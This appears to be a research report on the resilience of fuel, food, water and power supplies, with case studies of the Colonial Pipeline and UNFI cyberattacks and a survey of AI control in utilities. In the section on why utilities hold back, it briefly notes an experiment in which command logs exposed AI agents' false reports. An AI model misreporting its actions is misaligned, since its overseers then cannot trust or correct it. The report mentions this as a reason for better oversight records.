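Colonial Pipeline's own staff stopped the flow of fuel on 7 May 2021 after criminals attacked the company. Its lines run from the Gulf Coast to New York Harbor and carry about 100 million gallons a day, nearly half the fuel that the East Coast uses. Just before five in the morning, an employee found a ransom note on an office computer. A control-room supervisor ordered a shutdown, and by 6:10 all 5,500 miles of pipeline were shut down, according to the chief executive's statement to Congress, *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021).

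Staff feared that the attack would spread from the office network to the control system. Blount told senators in June that even a one percent chance of this justified the shutdown (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Threats to Critical Infrastructure*, hearing transcript, 2022). By then, investigators had found no sign that the attackers had reached the control system. Like the automatic trips in Spain, the shutdown protected the equipment but interrupted supply to customers. Blount still had a strong case, because a pipeline that its operators cannot monitor properly can burst, and repairs might have taken longer than checking the computers.

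Within hours of the attack, staff were running some local lines by hand. The US Department of Transportation says nearly a million barrels moved this way within days. That was less than a tenth of what the pipeline would normally have carried during the stoppage. Colonial considered running the whole system manually but judged that repairing the computers would be quicker. It began restarting the pipeline on the evening of 12 May, five and a half days after the shutdown. Crews had kept the pipes under pressure, read gauges in the field and driven over 29,000 miles to look for damage, which helped the lines restart safely.

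Petrol stations ran out although the region still had fuel. The International Energy Agency put stocks at about 20 days of demand, and the US Energy Information Administration reported that stocks in the southern part of the East Coast were 9% below their five-year average. But much of this fuel was in storage depots, while anxious customers were emptying the stations' tanks. An analyst told Fortune (2021) that many stations sold three or four times as much petrol as on a normal day.

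On Tuesday 11 May, 8.5% of North Carolina's petrol stations had run out of fuel. Later that week the figure reached 74.9%, according to the local television station ABC11 (2021). AgriNews (2021) reported that nearly 70% were still dry after the pipeline had begun to restart, because lorries had to refill thousands of stations. One senator said at the hearing that about 16,000 stations ran out across the country. The government let fuel drivers work longer hours and carry heavier loads. Colonial said on 17 May that it was delivering at normal levels, but it was still restoring seven of its finance systems a month after the attack.

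### A grocery wholesaler without its ordering system

United Natural Foods (UNFI) supplies about 30,000 grocery shops in North America, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *UNFI Restores Operations After Cyberattack, Cuts Profit Outlook for Fiscal 2025* (2025). On 5 June 2025 the company discovered an intruder in its network and took some systems offline. Fortune (2025) reported that UNFI told regulators the incident had affected its ability to fill and deliver orders.

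The company's statements in UNFI (2025) show that service returned gradually. On 11 June it was starting to restore ordering and receiving. By 13 June most of its distribution centres were shipping and receiving goods, partly through manual workarounds, but it still could not take electronic orders normally. It did not announce that its core systems were working again until 26 June. Press accounts differ on the length of the outage. The Record's *United Natural Foods says week-long cyber incident will impact quarterly income* describes a week-long incident, while the trade publication Grocery Dive calls it a multi-week outage. A week roughly matches the time most warehouses took to resume shipping, and the ordering systems took three weeks to recover.

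Customers found bare shelves in some shops, including branches of Whole Foods, UNFI's best-known client. Most of the food was still in the warehouses or with suppliers. UNFI estimated that it lost $350–400 million in sales, according to Claims Journal (2025), or about four to five days' worth in a year when it expected to sell about $31.7 billion of goods. Over the three weeks, UNFI therefore seems to have delivered about four fifths of its usual volume on average, though the first days must have been much worse than the last.

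### How far staff can get by hand

Maersk and UNFI both seem to have handled about 80% of their normal business while their computers were down, though both figures are rough and based on company reports. Colonial, operating its pipeline by hand, moved less than a tenth of its normal volume. Clerks can replace a missing database with telephones, paper and guesswork because someone can find and move each box or pallet separately. Running a pipeline by hand requires people at many sites to act together to keep pressure and flow balanced over thousands of miles.

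How much this helps a shopper depends on stocks and on what other shoppers do. A simple estimate of the time until a shop or petrol station runs out is

days = B ÷ (d − f)

B is the stock in days of normal sales, d is demand as a multiple of normal, and f is the share of normal deliveries that still arrives. A shop with three days' stock and 80% of its deliveries lasts 15 days if customers buy as usual, but just over four if they buy 50% more. Keeping customers calm can therefore matter as much as finding workarounds, and officials in North Carolina spent much of May 2021 asking drivers not to fill up unless they needed to.

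The staff who improvised relied on systems that the incidents had not disrupted. Maersk's employees could use WhatsApp because phones, mobile networks and electricity still worked. UNFI's customers could turn to other wholesalers, and lorries could bring petrol from depots that Colonial did not own. NotPetya was wider than the other two incidents, hitting about 7,000 companies by Skou's count, including the parcel carrier TNT, but most of the world's shipping carried on. If a common-mode failure stopped most wholesalers in a country, their rivals would have no spare capacity. In a blackout like the one in Spain and Portugal, staff would also lose phones and card payments.

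None of the outages lasted longer than about three weeks. People can work double shifts for that long, but probably not for three months. A 20% shortfall in supply that stocks cover for the first two weeks becomes a 20% shortage once the stocks run out. Staff also need to know how to do the work. Blount told senators that many of the people who had run pipelines manually were retiring or had already left, and that Colonial managed as well as it did in 2021 because a few of them still worked there.

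## How long stocks last and how long repair takes

If restoring a supply by hand takes three weeks, a month's stocks will cover the interruption, but three days' stocks will not. For every supply in this report, lasting harm begins when restoring it takes longer than stocks last and people have to go without. The severity of the harm depends on the supply. Most people can live for several weeks without food but only about three days without water, and a patient on a ventilator can die within minutes of losing power. Bottled water and generators shorten the time people go without.

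### The supplies on one scale

UkrAgroConsult's *Global grain production to decline in 2026* gives FAO's June forecast that cereal stocks will be 949 million tonnes at the end of the 2026/27 season. That is 31.7% of yearly use, or enough for about 116 days (0.317 × 365).

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) treats the world's projected surplus of nitrogen fertilizer for 2020, 14.5 million tonnes, as the available stock. Farmers were projected to use 118.8 million tonnes that year, so the surplus would last about six weeks at the average rate and less in spring. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, asks them to plan for 96 hours without outside help but does not require them to store 96 hours' worth of fuel. The figures for town water tanks and shop shelves are rules of thumb.

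| Supply | Buffer | Restoration time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid electricity, Spain | Seconds | About 18 hours in April 2025 | Red Eléctrica |
| Large transformers, worldwide | None without a spare | 12–24 months to make a new one | Moersdorf and colleagues |
| Tap water, Richmond, US | Roughly a day in a typical town's tanks | Five days in January 2025 | Virginia Department of Health |
| Chlorine for water treatment, US | About ten days if railways stop | A month to over a year to switch disinfectant | EPA; CISA |
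| Hospital generator fuel, US | Four days, if the hospital stores all it plans for | Five and a half days before Colonial's pipeline restarted | Joint Commission; Blount |
| Groceries, US | A few days in shops, longer in warehouses | About a week for most of one wholesaler's warehouses, three for its ordering system | UNFI |
| Nitrogen fertilizer, worldwide | About six weeks | More than nine months so far for exports through Hormuz | Moersdorf and colleagues; EconoTimes |
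| Cereals, worldwide | About 116 days | Up to a year, until the next harvest | UkrAgroConsult |

According to this table, American hospitals would have run out of generator fuel in May 2021 if they had also lost grid power. In practice, they would probably have coped, because depots in the region held about 20 days' fuel and lorries could still deliver it. Stocks held further up the supply chain help only while deliveries can continue.

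The transformer figure is several years old, and many buyers now wait longer because demand has grown. Utilities keep some spares and can often route power around a lost unit, so one failure rarely causes a long blackout. Losing dozens at once could cause one, because manufacturers build many large transformers to order and a spare from one substation may not fit another.

Nearly all the restoration times in the table depended on help from places the failure had not reached, such as the French grid in Spain's case. If the failure were everywhere, they would all be longer. A transformer factory needs electricity, steel and lorries, and the steelworks needs electricity too.

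### Blackouts of weeks and of a year

Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*, modelled how a blackout in the United States would affect the food supply over time. Their simulation links the grid, liquid fuels, the internet, transport and the workforce, and they checked it against Venezuela's 2019 blackouts. If the grid recovered within a few weeks or months, people would eat much less, but fair sharing would probably still give everyone enough calories. If most of the continental United States needed a year to recover, famine could follow.

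The condition about fair sharing matters a great deal because a country can have enough calories in total while some of its cities have none. Sharing food fairly requires records, fuel and people willing to follow instructions. Computers may make this harder. *What happens when the machines stop* describes simulations of two prolonged blackouts in which heavy digitization badly damaged the food system's resilience. That fits what happened at the American ports and warehouses that lost their databases, though those sites still had electricity.

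### Farming after the loss of industry

In a global catastrophic infrastructure loss, electricity and industry would fail across most of the world for a year or more. Moersdorf and colleagues name four possible causes: nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, an extreme solar storm, coordinated cyberattacks, and a pandemic so deadly that essential staff stay at home. They estimate how such a loss would affect maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, which together supply 57% of the calories in human diets.

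Their method was to compare farmland around the world as it was in about 2010. They divided it into cells roughly nine kilometres across at the equator. For each cell they collected the yield, the nitrogen from fertilizer and manure, the pesticides, the share of land under irrigation, whether farmers used machinery, and the class of temperature, moisture and soil. They then fitted a generalized linear model for each crop. It has the form

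ln(expected yield) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where each x is one of the inputs or conditions and each b is a number that the fitting procedure chooses. The yields themselves scatter around the expected value in a gamma distribution, a skewed curve that never goes below zero.

Because of the logarithm, each input multiplies the yield instead of adding a fixed number of tonnes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that machinery multiplies a field's yield by 1.3 and nitrogen by 1.5. Losing both would divide the yield by 1.95, a fall of 49%.

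The researchers fitted the model to 80% of the cells and tested it on the rest. They measured fit with McFadden's ρ², which is zero if the inputs do not help predict yields. By convention, 0.2 to 0.4 counts as an excellent fit.

They then changed the inputs in two phases. In the first year, farmers still have diesel, about 12% of their usual fertilizer and a similar share of their pesticides, but no irrigation from powered pumps. People slaughter most livestock for food, so there is little manure. From the second year there is no fuel, fertilizer or pesticide. Cattle pull the ploughs, one animal for every five hectares, and their manure is the only nitrogen farmers add. Each animal supplies about 40 kilograms of nitrogen a year, or eight kilograms per hectare, while a heavily fertilized maize field now gets 150 or more.

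| Crop | Fit (ρ²) | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | 0.47 | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 0.40 | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 0.32 | 15% | 42% |
| Wheat | 0.36 | 37% | 48% |

Soybeans do fairly well at first because they get nitrogen from the air, but they depend heavily on machinery. Average losses in later years are about 48% in North America and Oceania and 44% in Europe and South America. Some heavily industrialised farming regions, such as Central Europe, could lose up to 75%. Africa loses about 26% both at first and in later years, because many of its farmers use few industrial inputs.

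### How far to trust the yield figures

The model compares different regions, but the scenario is about what happens to a region over time. A region that uses little fertilizer today also has different seeds, and its farmers know how to work without machines. An Iowa farmer who lost diesel and fertilizer would have neither advantage. Most maize farmers buy new hybrid seed each year, and seed saved from hybrids tends to yield less. Moersdorf and colleagues lacked the data to include crop varieties or seed supply, and they expect real losses to be larger than their estimates. Earlier work they cite put the fall in yields at 60%.

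The model also predicts that rice yields would rise by more than 10% without pesticides, which is hard to believe. The data probably don't separate the effect of pesticides from that of something else that differs between regions. The model also predicts low yields poorly and tends to overestimate them, so the small losses in Africa may partly be an artefact.

The model probably overestimates the harvest lost in the first year, because each extra kilogram of nitrogen in the model raises the yield by the same percentage. On real fields the first kilograms raise the yield most, so keeping 12% of the fertilizer would save more of the harvest than the model predicts.

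The study estimates diesel stocks at 147 million tonnes of oil equivalent and farm use at 111 million tonnes a year, so the stocks could supply farms for about 16 months. But the world normally burns that much diesel in roughly six weeks. The stocks would last farmers 16 months only if hospitals, water pumps and lorries used almost none of the fuel, or if someone could enforce rationing without working communications.

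Moersdorf and colleagues assume enough transport survives to supply farmers and take food to market. They omit people leaving the cities, the health of draft animals, and changes farmers might make, such as new crop rotations. They also omit drinking water, although in a worldwide blackout people would run short of safe water months before they ran short of grain. A forecast of the second harvest is therefore a poor guide to how many people would be alive and well enough to bring it in.

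### What would happen to food imports

Many countries would lose imports as well as part of their own harvest. In *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) applied the later-year yields to a network of the world's food trade in 2022, in which each link is the tonnage one country sells to another. In their model, if an exporter's yield falls by 30%, all its exports fall by 30%. A country's loss of imports is the average of its suppliers' losses, weighted by how much it buys from each. For example, a country that gets 60% of its imported wheat from a supplier whose yield falls by 45%, and the rest from one whose yield falls by 20%, would lose 35% of its wheat imports (0.6 × 45% + 0.4 × 20%).

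Jehn and colleagues found that most countries would lose 25–50% of their food imports. Most would lose 20–30% of their wheat and rice imports and 20–40% of their soybean imports, though some African and European countries would lose 40–60% of their wheat imports. The losses are fairly even across the world because almost every exporter relies on industrial inputs. In their model, most countries would lose between half and all of their imports after a nuclear war that darkened the sky.

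The assumption that exports shrink in proportion to the harvest is optimistic. Suppose a country grows 100 million tonnes, eats 80 and exports 20. If its harvest falls by 30%, to 70 million tonnes, it still exports 14 in the model, leaving 56 for its own people. A real government would probably ban exports long before that, and importers would get nothing. Jehn and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their results as the least change to expect. They also leave out the loss of transport, though ships need fuel and working ports. They think that with such effects included, losing infrastructure could harm trade more than a darkened sky would.

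Trade also depends on a few exporters. When Jehn and colleagues removed the most active exporters from the trade network one by one, the network collapsed after 10–20% of them had gone. It weakened only slowly when countries were removed at random.

### Proposals for feeding people without industry

Most of the research on this scenario comes from people connected with one small nonprofit, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED). Its researchers helped write the yield study, the trade study and the American blackout model. Few outside groups have tested the results.

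ALLFED's simplest proposal is to stop using crops for animal feed and biofuel. *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025) reports that animal feed takes 36% of the calories in the world's crops, and biofuels and other uses another 9%. If people ate all the world's crops themselves, they would have about 70% more calories than now. The maize that the United States turned into ethanol in 2022 contained enough calories for about 600 million people.

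If later harvests are 35–48% smaller, as in the yield study, 52–65% of today's crop remains. Multiplying that by 1.7 gives 88–111% of the calories people now get, so the world might have nearly enough food on average even without industry. But much of the spare grain would be in places like Iowa and Mato Grosso, far from most of the people who needed it, and there would be little fuel to move it. Famine in this scenario would depend at least as much on transport and politics as on yields.

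Other proposals would replace what the grid and industry normally provide. Researchers have studied how to extract protein from leaves and how to generate electricity with a car engine that runs on gas from heated wood. They have also shown that people can heat a home by converting its oven into a wood-burning stove, as JuanGarcia, Denkenberger and colleagues report in *ALLFED's 2025 Highlights* (2025). Moersdorf and colleagues suggest using the first year, while tractors still run, to build wagons and hand tools and to teach farmers older methods.

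Some well-known emergency foods would not help, because making them requires factories. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) concludes that the United States could probably feed itself without farms, largely by growing edible bacteria on natural gas. That result assumes today's manufacturing and supply chains, which this scenario removes.

One of several reasons to doubt the whole programme is that the scenario may be unlikely. ALLFED's *How catastrophes impact access to food* says that even a solar storm as strong as the one in 1859 is unlikely to cause such a loss directly, although Moersdorf and colleagues list solar storms among the main causes. ALLFED also says it is unclear how likely the other threats are to lead to a global catastrophe. No country has ever lost all electricity and industry for a year.

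The proposals also may not work at scale. García Martínez and colleagues repeatedly call for pilot tests, for example of how quickly farmers could switch to unfamiliar crops. *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade*, a study of nuclear winter, warns that poor preparation, conflict or economic collapse would hinder adaptation, and a worldwide blackout could bring all of these. In 2023 ALLFED described the collapse of infrastructure as its "more neglected line of research", and in 2025 a loss of funding forced it to halve its budget.

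Baum et al. (2015) support making food supplies more resilient but argue that trying to maximise resilience would be unwise, because money spent preparing for a catastrophe can't be spent preventing one. This objection applies much less to the cheapest measures. For instance, ALLFED is campaigning for an American rule that would automatically pause biofuel production in a global food shock. The rule would cost little in normal years and would free grain without requiring new warehouses.

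### What governments keep in reserve

Estimates of the world's total food stocks range from four to seven months, and countries differ widely in how much they hold and who holds it. Finland's state stockpile has long contained at least six months' grain for human consumption. Switzerland requires companies to keep three to four months' supply of staples such as rice, sugar and cooking oil, which they rotate through normal trade. China and India hold large public grain stocks. The United States sold the last wheat in its emergency reserve for food aid in 2008 and has since held the reserve as money. Money is useful in a local shortage, when someone else has grain to sell, but would help little in a global one.

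Moersdorf and colleagues point out that buying grain for larger reserves can raise food prices and make hunger worse now, even if nothing goes wrong later. A six-month reserve also leaves a six-month gap if recovery takes a year, so it helps most when a country uses the time to restore supplies or change what it grows.

The location of grain stocks matters as much as their size. Exports from the main Ukrainian and Russian ports on the Black Sea and the Sea of Azov fell below 500,000 tonnes in September 2026, from 7.8 million a year earlier, according to Good (2026), in *UN Sees Global Wheat Trade Falling as Black Sea Shipments Slump*. In November, FAO forecast that world cereal trade would shrink by 3.3% in 2026/27. The same month, the World Bank's *Food prices climb as conflicts and El Niño tighten grain supplies* (2026) described food inventories as tightening, although FAO expected stocks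 to grow. Part of the difference may be that FAO's total includes wheat stranded around the Black Sea. That wheat does not make stocks last longer in Egypt or Turkey, where importers normally buy much of their wheat from the region.

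## Which decisions AI systems already make in utilities and industry

AI now sets chlorine doses at waterworks in South Korea and moves valves on a distillation tower in Japan, and it has shut down hydroelectric generators in a Chinese county. In most other places it only predicts or advises, and a person decides. None of the blackouts, shortages and shutdowns described so far began with a decision by an AI operator.

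### A scale of authority

The table lists the kinds of authority an AI operator can have, using the town's water tank as the example.

| Authority | What the AI operator does | In the tank example |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Predicts demand, weather or breakdowns | Estimates how much water the town will use tomorrow |
| Advice | Recommends an action that a person accepts or rejects | Suggests filling the tank to 4.5 metres tonight |
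| Set-point changes within limits | Sends new targets to the ordinary control system | Picks any depth between three and five metres |
| Closed-loop control | Reads sensors and adjusts valves or motors continuously | Varies the pump's speed every minute |
| Direct action | Starts, stops or switches equipment | Shuts down the pump or connects another district |
| Indirect power | Decides on maintenance, purchases or staff's tasks | Postpones the inspection of the backup level probe |

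The first five are ordered from least authority to most. Indirect power is outside this order because an AI operator can have it without any connection to the equipment. For example, Richmond's dead backup batteries were missing from the water plant's maintenance schedule. Software that writes such schedules never sends commands to pumps, so limits on set-points would not stop it from omitting an item.

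An AI operator's official place on the scale can also understate its influence. If staff accept nearly every recommendation, advice works much like control.

The word "agent" causes some confusion here because it refers to two kinds of program. Yokogawa, a Japanese company that makes control systems, uses it for programs trained by reinforcement learning, which try out actions in a simulator and learn which ones score well. Such a program can do little beyond the job it was built for, such as deciding how far to open two valves. A language-model agent can read documents, use other software and take on tasks it wasn't trained for. In the utilities and plants that have published details, older kinds of machine learning control the equipment, and language models mostly help with maintenance and planning.

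### Forecasts and advice

*Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that electric utilities use AI to forecast demand and decide which maintenance to do first. Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York City, uses it to spot failing equipment and improve inspections, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The New York Power Authority uses it to analyse drone data on trees and other plants near its lines.

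Through the Genesis Mission, an American government programme that applies AI to research, the U.S. Department of Energy wants AI to make decisions about planning, operating and securing the grid 20 to 100 times faster. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the programme pays for tools that manage grid operations and support operators in real time. One project is a $14.2 million model that is meant to simulate a billion ways of adding new customers to the grid in 24 hours, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid*. The three-year research project will produce a forecasting tool that does not switch any equipment.

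Grid dispatchers in the Chinese city of Jiaxing get advice from a program that the local grid company calls a virtual chief dispatcher. China Daily (2025) reported that a dispatcher used it on 30 July 2025, a few hours after a typhoon came ashore, to deal with a fault that had tripped equipment. An expert quoted by Dialogue Earth said that AI mostly assists people's decisions on China's grids. Zhang Shuwei, an economist, told the same outlet that AI's effect is limited even in that role.

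Fertilizer companies also use AI mainly for advice. EuroChem has installed machine-learning systems that suggest better settings at all its ammonia plants in Russia (Viktorov, 2025, *EuroChem rolls out machine learning systems across its ammonia plants in Russia*). The company says the systems save millions of roubles a year, but that figure is vague and could be small, since a million roubles is only about $13,000.

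At the Qatar Fertilizer Company (QAFCO), software recommends how to run the ammonia plants, and operators decide whether to follow the recommendations. QAFCO reports in *AI in Action*, a case study by the software's vendor, Baker Hughes, that daily ammonia output rose by 0.8%. It also reports avoiding about 566 hours of lost production in two years, 80 of them through an early warning about one compressor.

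QAFCO planned to have software dividing production targets among all its ammonia and urea plants by 2027, based on product prices and the supply of carbon dioxide. It presented this work in autumn 2025, before the Strait of Hormuz closed. Setting production targets is a much bigger decision than adjusting a furnace, and is similar to the decision CF Industries' managers made when they stopped their British plants in 2021.

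Accounts of a third fertilizer plant, SOCAR Carbamide in Azerbaijan, disagree about how much the AI decides. In *Modernizing a national industrial champion*, McKinsey, the consultancy that helped build the system, describes an engine that "adjusts more than 150 control settings" and helped raise output by 21%. In AZERTAC's *Inside SOCAR Carbamide's Smart Chemical Plant*, SOCAR describes a "near-autonomous" system that makes recommendations and helps operators.

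The savings estimates also differ. McKinsey reports a 24% improvement in natural-gas efficiency, while SOCAR counted seven million cubic metres of gas saved in 2024. That is around 2% of the several hundred million cubic metres needed to make the roughly 650,000 tonnes of urea the plant can produce in a year. The two figures may cover different periods and methods, but SOCAR's is easier to believe because *AI and the nitrogen industry* (Nitrogen+Syngas, 2025) puts typical energy savings from AI at 2–15%.

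### Control of valves, doses and cooling

ENEOS Materials, a Japanese company, has let AI control part of a chemical plant for more than four years. Its plant in Yokkaichi has a tower that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article that Yokogawa sponsored, explains how the company handed over the job:

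1. Engineers built a simulator from the plant's data and trained the AI on it.
2. For six months, operators reviewed the AI's recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted.
3. In January and February 2022, the AI moved the valves itself for 35 days. No one had to take over, and the product stayed within specification.

The AI can change only those two valves, within fixed limits. The plant kept its alarms and the interlocks that stop equipment in unsafe conditions, and operators can switch the AI off and return to ordinary control. The tower used about 40% less steam than under manual control. The saving is unusually large, partly because ENEOS chose a job that conventional automation had not done well.

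Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that during the 35 days, several operators phoned a manager to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had never considered. The operators now trust it with the job.

Yokogawa has since used the same method at Fadhili, a Saudi gas plant owned by the oil company Aramco. Several reinforcement-learning agents there control a unit that removes carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulfide, a source of sulfur for fertilizer, from raw gas. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports that Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them through the existing control system so that its safety functions still applied. IoT M2M Council's *Yokogawa implements agentic AI for Aramco* reports that, in early results, use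 of steam and amine (which absorbs the unwanted gases) fell by 10–15%, electricity use fell by about 5%, and operators had to step in much less often. The companies were still evaluating the system when they released these figures.

K-water, South Korea's state water company, has given AI more control over an essential supply. In *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025), the company describes software for eight processes, from intake to final treatment. Every one to five minutes, the software calculates settings for the inlet valves, coagulant and chlorine dosing, and other equipment. To choose a coagulant dose, it sorts the river water into one of ten types, such as very cloudy or full of algae, and applies a model trained on the plant's past data. The models use older methods, including random forests, which combine the results of many decision trees. K-water says operators took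 more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change in the water.

The company has built the system at 43 plants. People play little part in setting chemical doses at its Hwaseong plant, according to notes by the Tokyo Metropolitan Government, but 25 employees work there in shifts. Shin does not explain in the slides how far the AI may change the chlorine dose, which independent automatic shutdowns remain or how staff can override the AI.

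K-water spent $34.6 million on the project and expects to save about $6.8 million a year, so the system should pay for itself in roughly five years. Almost half of the saving comes from cheaper equipment inspection, more than from chemicals or electricity. Aquatech's *Korea K-water collaborates with OpenAI for water management plan* reports that a World Economic Forum citation credits the system with cutting chemical use by 19% and power use by 10%. In an early trial at Hwaseong, chemical use fell by only 4%.

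Other Korean water utilities are doing something similar on a smaller scale. Daejeon planned to start full operation of automatic coagulant dosing at one plant in May 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*. During a trial at a sewage works in Guri, chemical use fell by 14% and the air blown into the tanks by 28%, as Asia Business Daily's *Stable Water Quality Management and Energy Savings* reports.

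A Korean research institute's system uses seven models to predict how much coagulant a water treatment plant will need every hour, then tests the dose in a virtual copy of the plant before using it in the real one, according to Asia Business Daily's *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals*. This test can catch a calculation error, but it would miss a measurement error if the virtual plant used the same faulty sensor.

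The best-known use of AI to control refrigeration is in data centres. In 2018 Google let a system from its AI company DeepMind run the cooling at several of them. The AI chose new settings every five minutes, the local control system checked them against the operators' limits, and staff could take back control at any time. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%. Cold-store companies have published much less about what their software is allowed to change. Some programs vary a frozen store's temperature with the price of electricity. That counts as changing set-points within limits, though it also changes the store's buffer.

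Some sellers say their AI does more than advise the operators of ammonia plants. Imubit's *Ammonia production process* describes software that writes new set-points every minute within limits the plant's engineers choose. The Chinese company Envision calls its wind- and solar-powered ammonia plant in Inner Mongolia "fully AI-enabled", but New Energy World noted that it gave no details. The plant makes 320,000 tonnes a year, so it would be an important example if Envision explained what the AI controls.

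### Starting, stopping and switching equipment

In Xinchang, a county in eastern China, the grid company is testing a reinforcement-learning system. On 12 June 2026, solar output rose so much that power began to flow backwards through the local network. The AI ordered hydroelectric units to stop and changed how five power lines were operating, which ended the reverse flow, according to Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026).

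These were local lines at 10 and 35 kilovolts, far below the 400-kilovolt network involved in Spain's blackout. Such lines normally also have protective relays that trip independently. A bad command from a system like this would therefore more likely cut power to a district than to a country.

Honeywell, an American maker of control systems, is testing AI in the control room of a petrochemical plant in Abu Dhabi. According to *Honeywell powers industry first AI autonomous energy facility* (2026), the plant's owner, Borouge, completed a trial during live production that showed the "potential" to raise efficiency by up to 20%, though this figure is a projection. Indian Chemical News' *Honeywell pushes industrial automation toward autonomous control rooms* (2026) reports that Honeywell introduced the product in June and that it can recommend corrective actions and in some cases carry them out.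 Borouge makes plastics, but refineries and gas plants also use Honeywell's control systems.

Transport has the most visible examples. Aurora, an American company, began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the driver's seat in spring 2025, after about 1,200 driverless miles. Within weeks it put an observer back in the seat at the request of the lorries' manufacturer, though Aurora said the lorries did not need one. An automatic shutdown independent of the AI is hard to design for a lorry, because cutting the engine on a motorway could cause a crash. The AI itself therefore has to find a safe place to stop when something goes wrong.

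Driverless machines at ports do not necessarily use AI. Driverless vehicles have carried containers at Rotterdam since 1993, following routes assigned by the terminal's software. They depend on terminal software, as did the lorry drivers at Maersk's New Jersey terminal when its gate stopped working in 2017.

### Why most utilities hold back

One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. This is one person's judgment, not a survey finding, but missing records are a real problem after an accident, when engineers need to know whether a sensor, a program or a person was wrong. Records were incomplete even at Taum Sauk, where no AI was involved.

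A useful record must include more than the AI's own explanation. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) calls for logs that reveal tampering, records of the software tools an agent used, and saved versions of its policies. In Joo and Kim's experiment, the record of commands exposed the agents' false reports.

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their rules for it. This inventory is the first step in what Utility Dive called an audit. The commission warned of a "growing dependency" on systems that can produce false information, be set up wrongly or fail in unfamiliar conditions. It plans to compare the utilities' rules with commonly accepted standards for governing AI.

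Arizona's regulators have also opened a case on AI. EEPower's article on the case, *Arizona's AI docket previews what utilities will need to prove*, argues that AI should be free to monitor and recommend, but that every change to the grid should trace back to a human decision or a procedure that people approved. If people approved a procedure like the one at ENEOS, an AI could meet this standard while moving equipment all day without asking anyone.

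Utilities also worry about liability. Utility Dive published a warning that a utility would violate the rules if it couldn't explain its AI monitoring tools to auditors, and that making up an explanation afterwards could be worse. Having a person approve each step makes it easier to say who was responsible, even if that person rarely disagrees with the AI.

Old equipment slows adoption too. EuroChem needed almost two years to develop and install its system, partly because each ammonia workshop had different hardware and automation. Nitrogen+Syngas lists missing timestamps, inconsistent units, drifting sensors and too few recorded failures for the AI to learn from as obstacles. A model can also become unreliable when a plant changes its raw materials or replaces equipment. A Siemens Energy executive interviewed in *Trusted Control Is the Foundation for AI in Power Generation* (Larson, 2026)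 says power stations have similar needs. The differences between plants are expensive, but they also make it harder for one faulty model to spread to all of them.

Managers' caution may slow the adoption of AI as much as any technical problem. Roberts (2026) writes in *Why can't utilities innovate?* that every utility wants to be the third to try a new technology. According to a commentary in POWER Magazine, utilities are slowly adopting lower-risk uses of AI that do not endanger their operations.

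### How far each supply is from running itself

| Supply | Greatest authority in the cases above | Status | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Direct action on local lines and generators | Pilot in one Chinese county | Run national grids and restart them after blackouts |
| Nitrogen fertilizer | Advice, possibly set-point changes at SOCAR | Routine use | Approve most settings, start and repair plants |
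| Water | Closed-loop control of treatment and dosing | Routine use at K-water | Supervise, test samples, repair equipment |
| Refrigeration | Set-point changes within limits | Routine use in data centres, few details for food | Load stores, repair compressors |
| Transport | Driving lorries on a fixed route | Early commercial service | Drive most lorries, load, refuel and repair them |

Water treatment is the closest to autonomous operation, at least in South Korea. K-water (2025) plans to expand unmanned operation gradually. Its October 2025 agreement with OpenAI covers language models for the water industry and frameworks for running plants autonomously, according to Bluefield Research's *K-water Builds Global Momentum with AI-Powered Solutions* (2025). But even K-water's most automated plants need people for repairs such as fixing a broken pump, and every other supply in the table also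 needs people for repairs.

AI is probably gaining indirect power over plants faster than direct control, because indirect power avoids most of the barriers to direct control. A language model can read the manuals for a 40-year-old compressor without being connected to it, and nobody has to prove that the model is safe to operate the plant.

Maintenance seems to be the area where AI decision-making is growing fastest, although nobody has published counts to confirm this. SOCAR's system writes work orders automatically when it predicts a failure, and a language model helps engineers find the cause by searching about 20,000 equipment manuals. McKinsey says these tools cut unplanned maintenance by 66%. Li reports in *China's power grids gear up for large-scale robot rollout* that State Grid, China's largest grid company, planned to spend roughly 6.8 billion yuan in 2026 on about 8,500 robots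 for inspections, repairs on live lines and other work. People will still decide where many of these robots go, but software that ranks the repairs will influence those decisions.

Honeywell is promoting AI agents that advise control-room operators as a way for less experienced staff to run a plant as well as the veterans who are retiring, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition for Borouge International*. An operator who has never run the plant without that help will find it harder to tell when the advice is wrong. Planners are getting similar tools. China Southern Power Grid (2026) demonstrated an agent that took ten minutes to write a plan for a local network, including the network's layout and risks.

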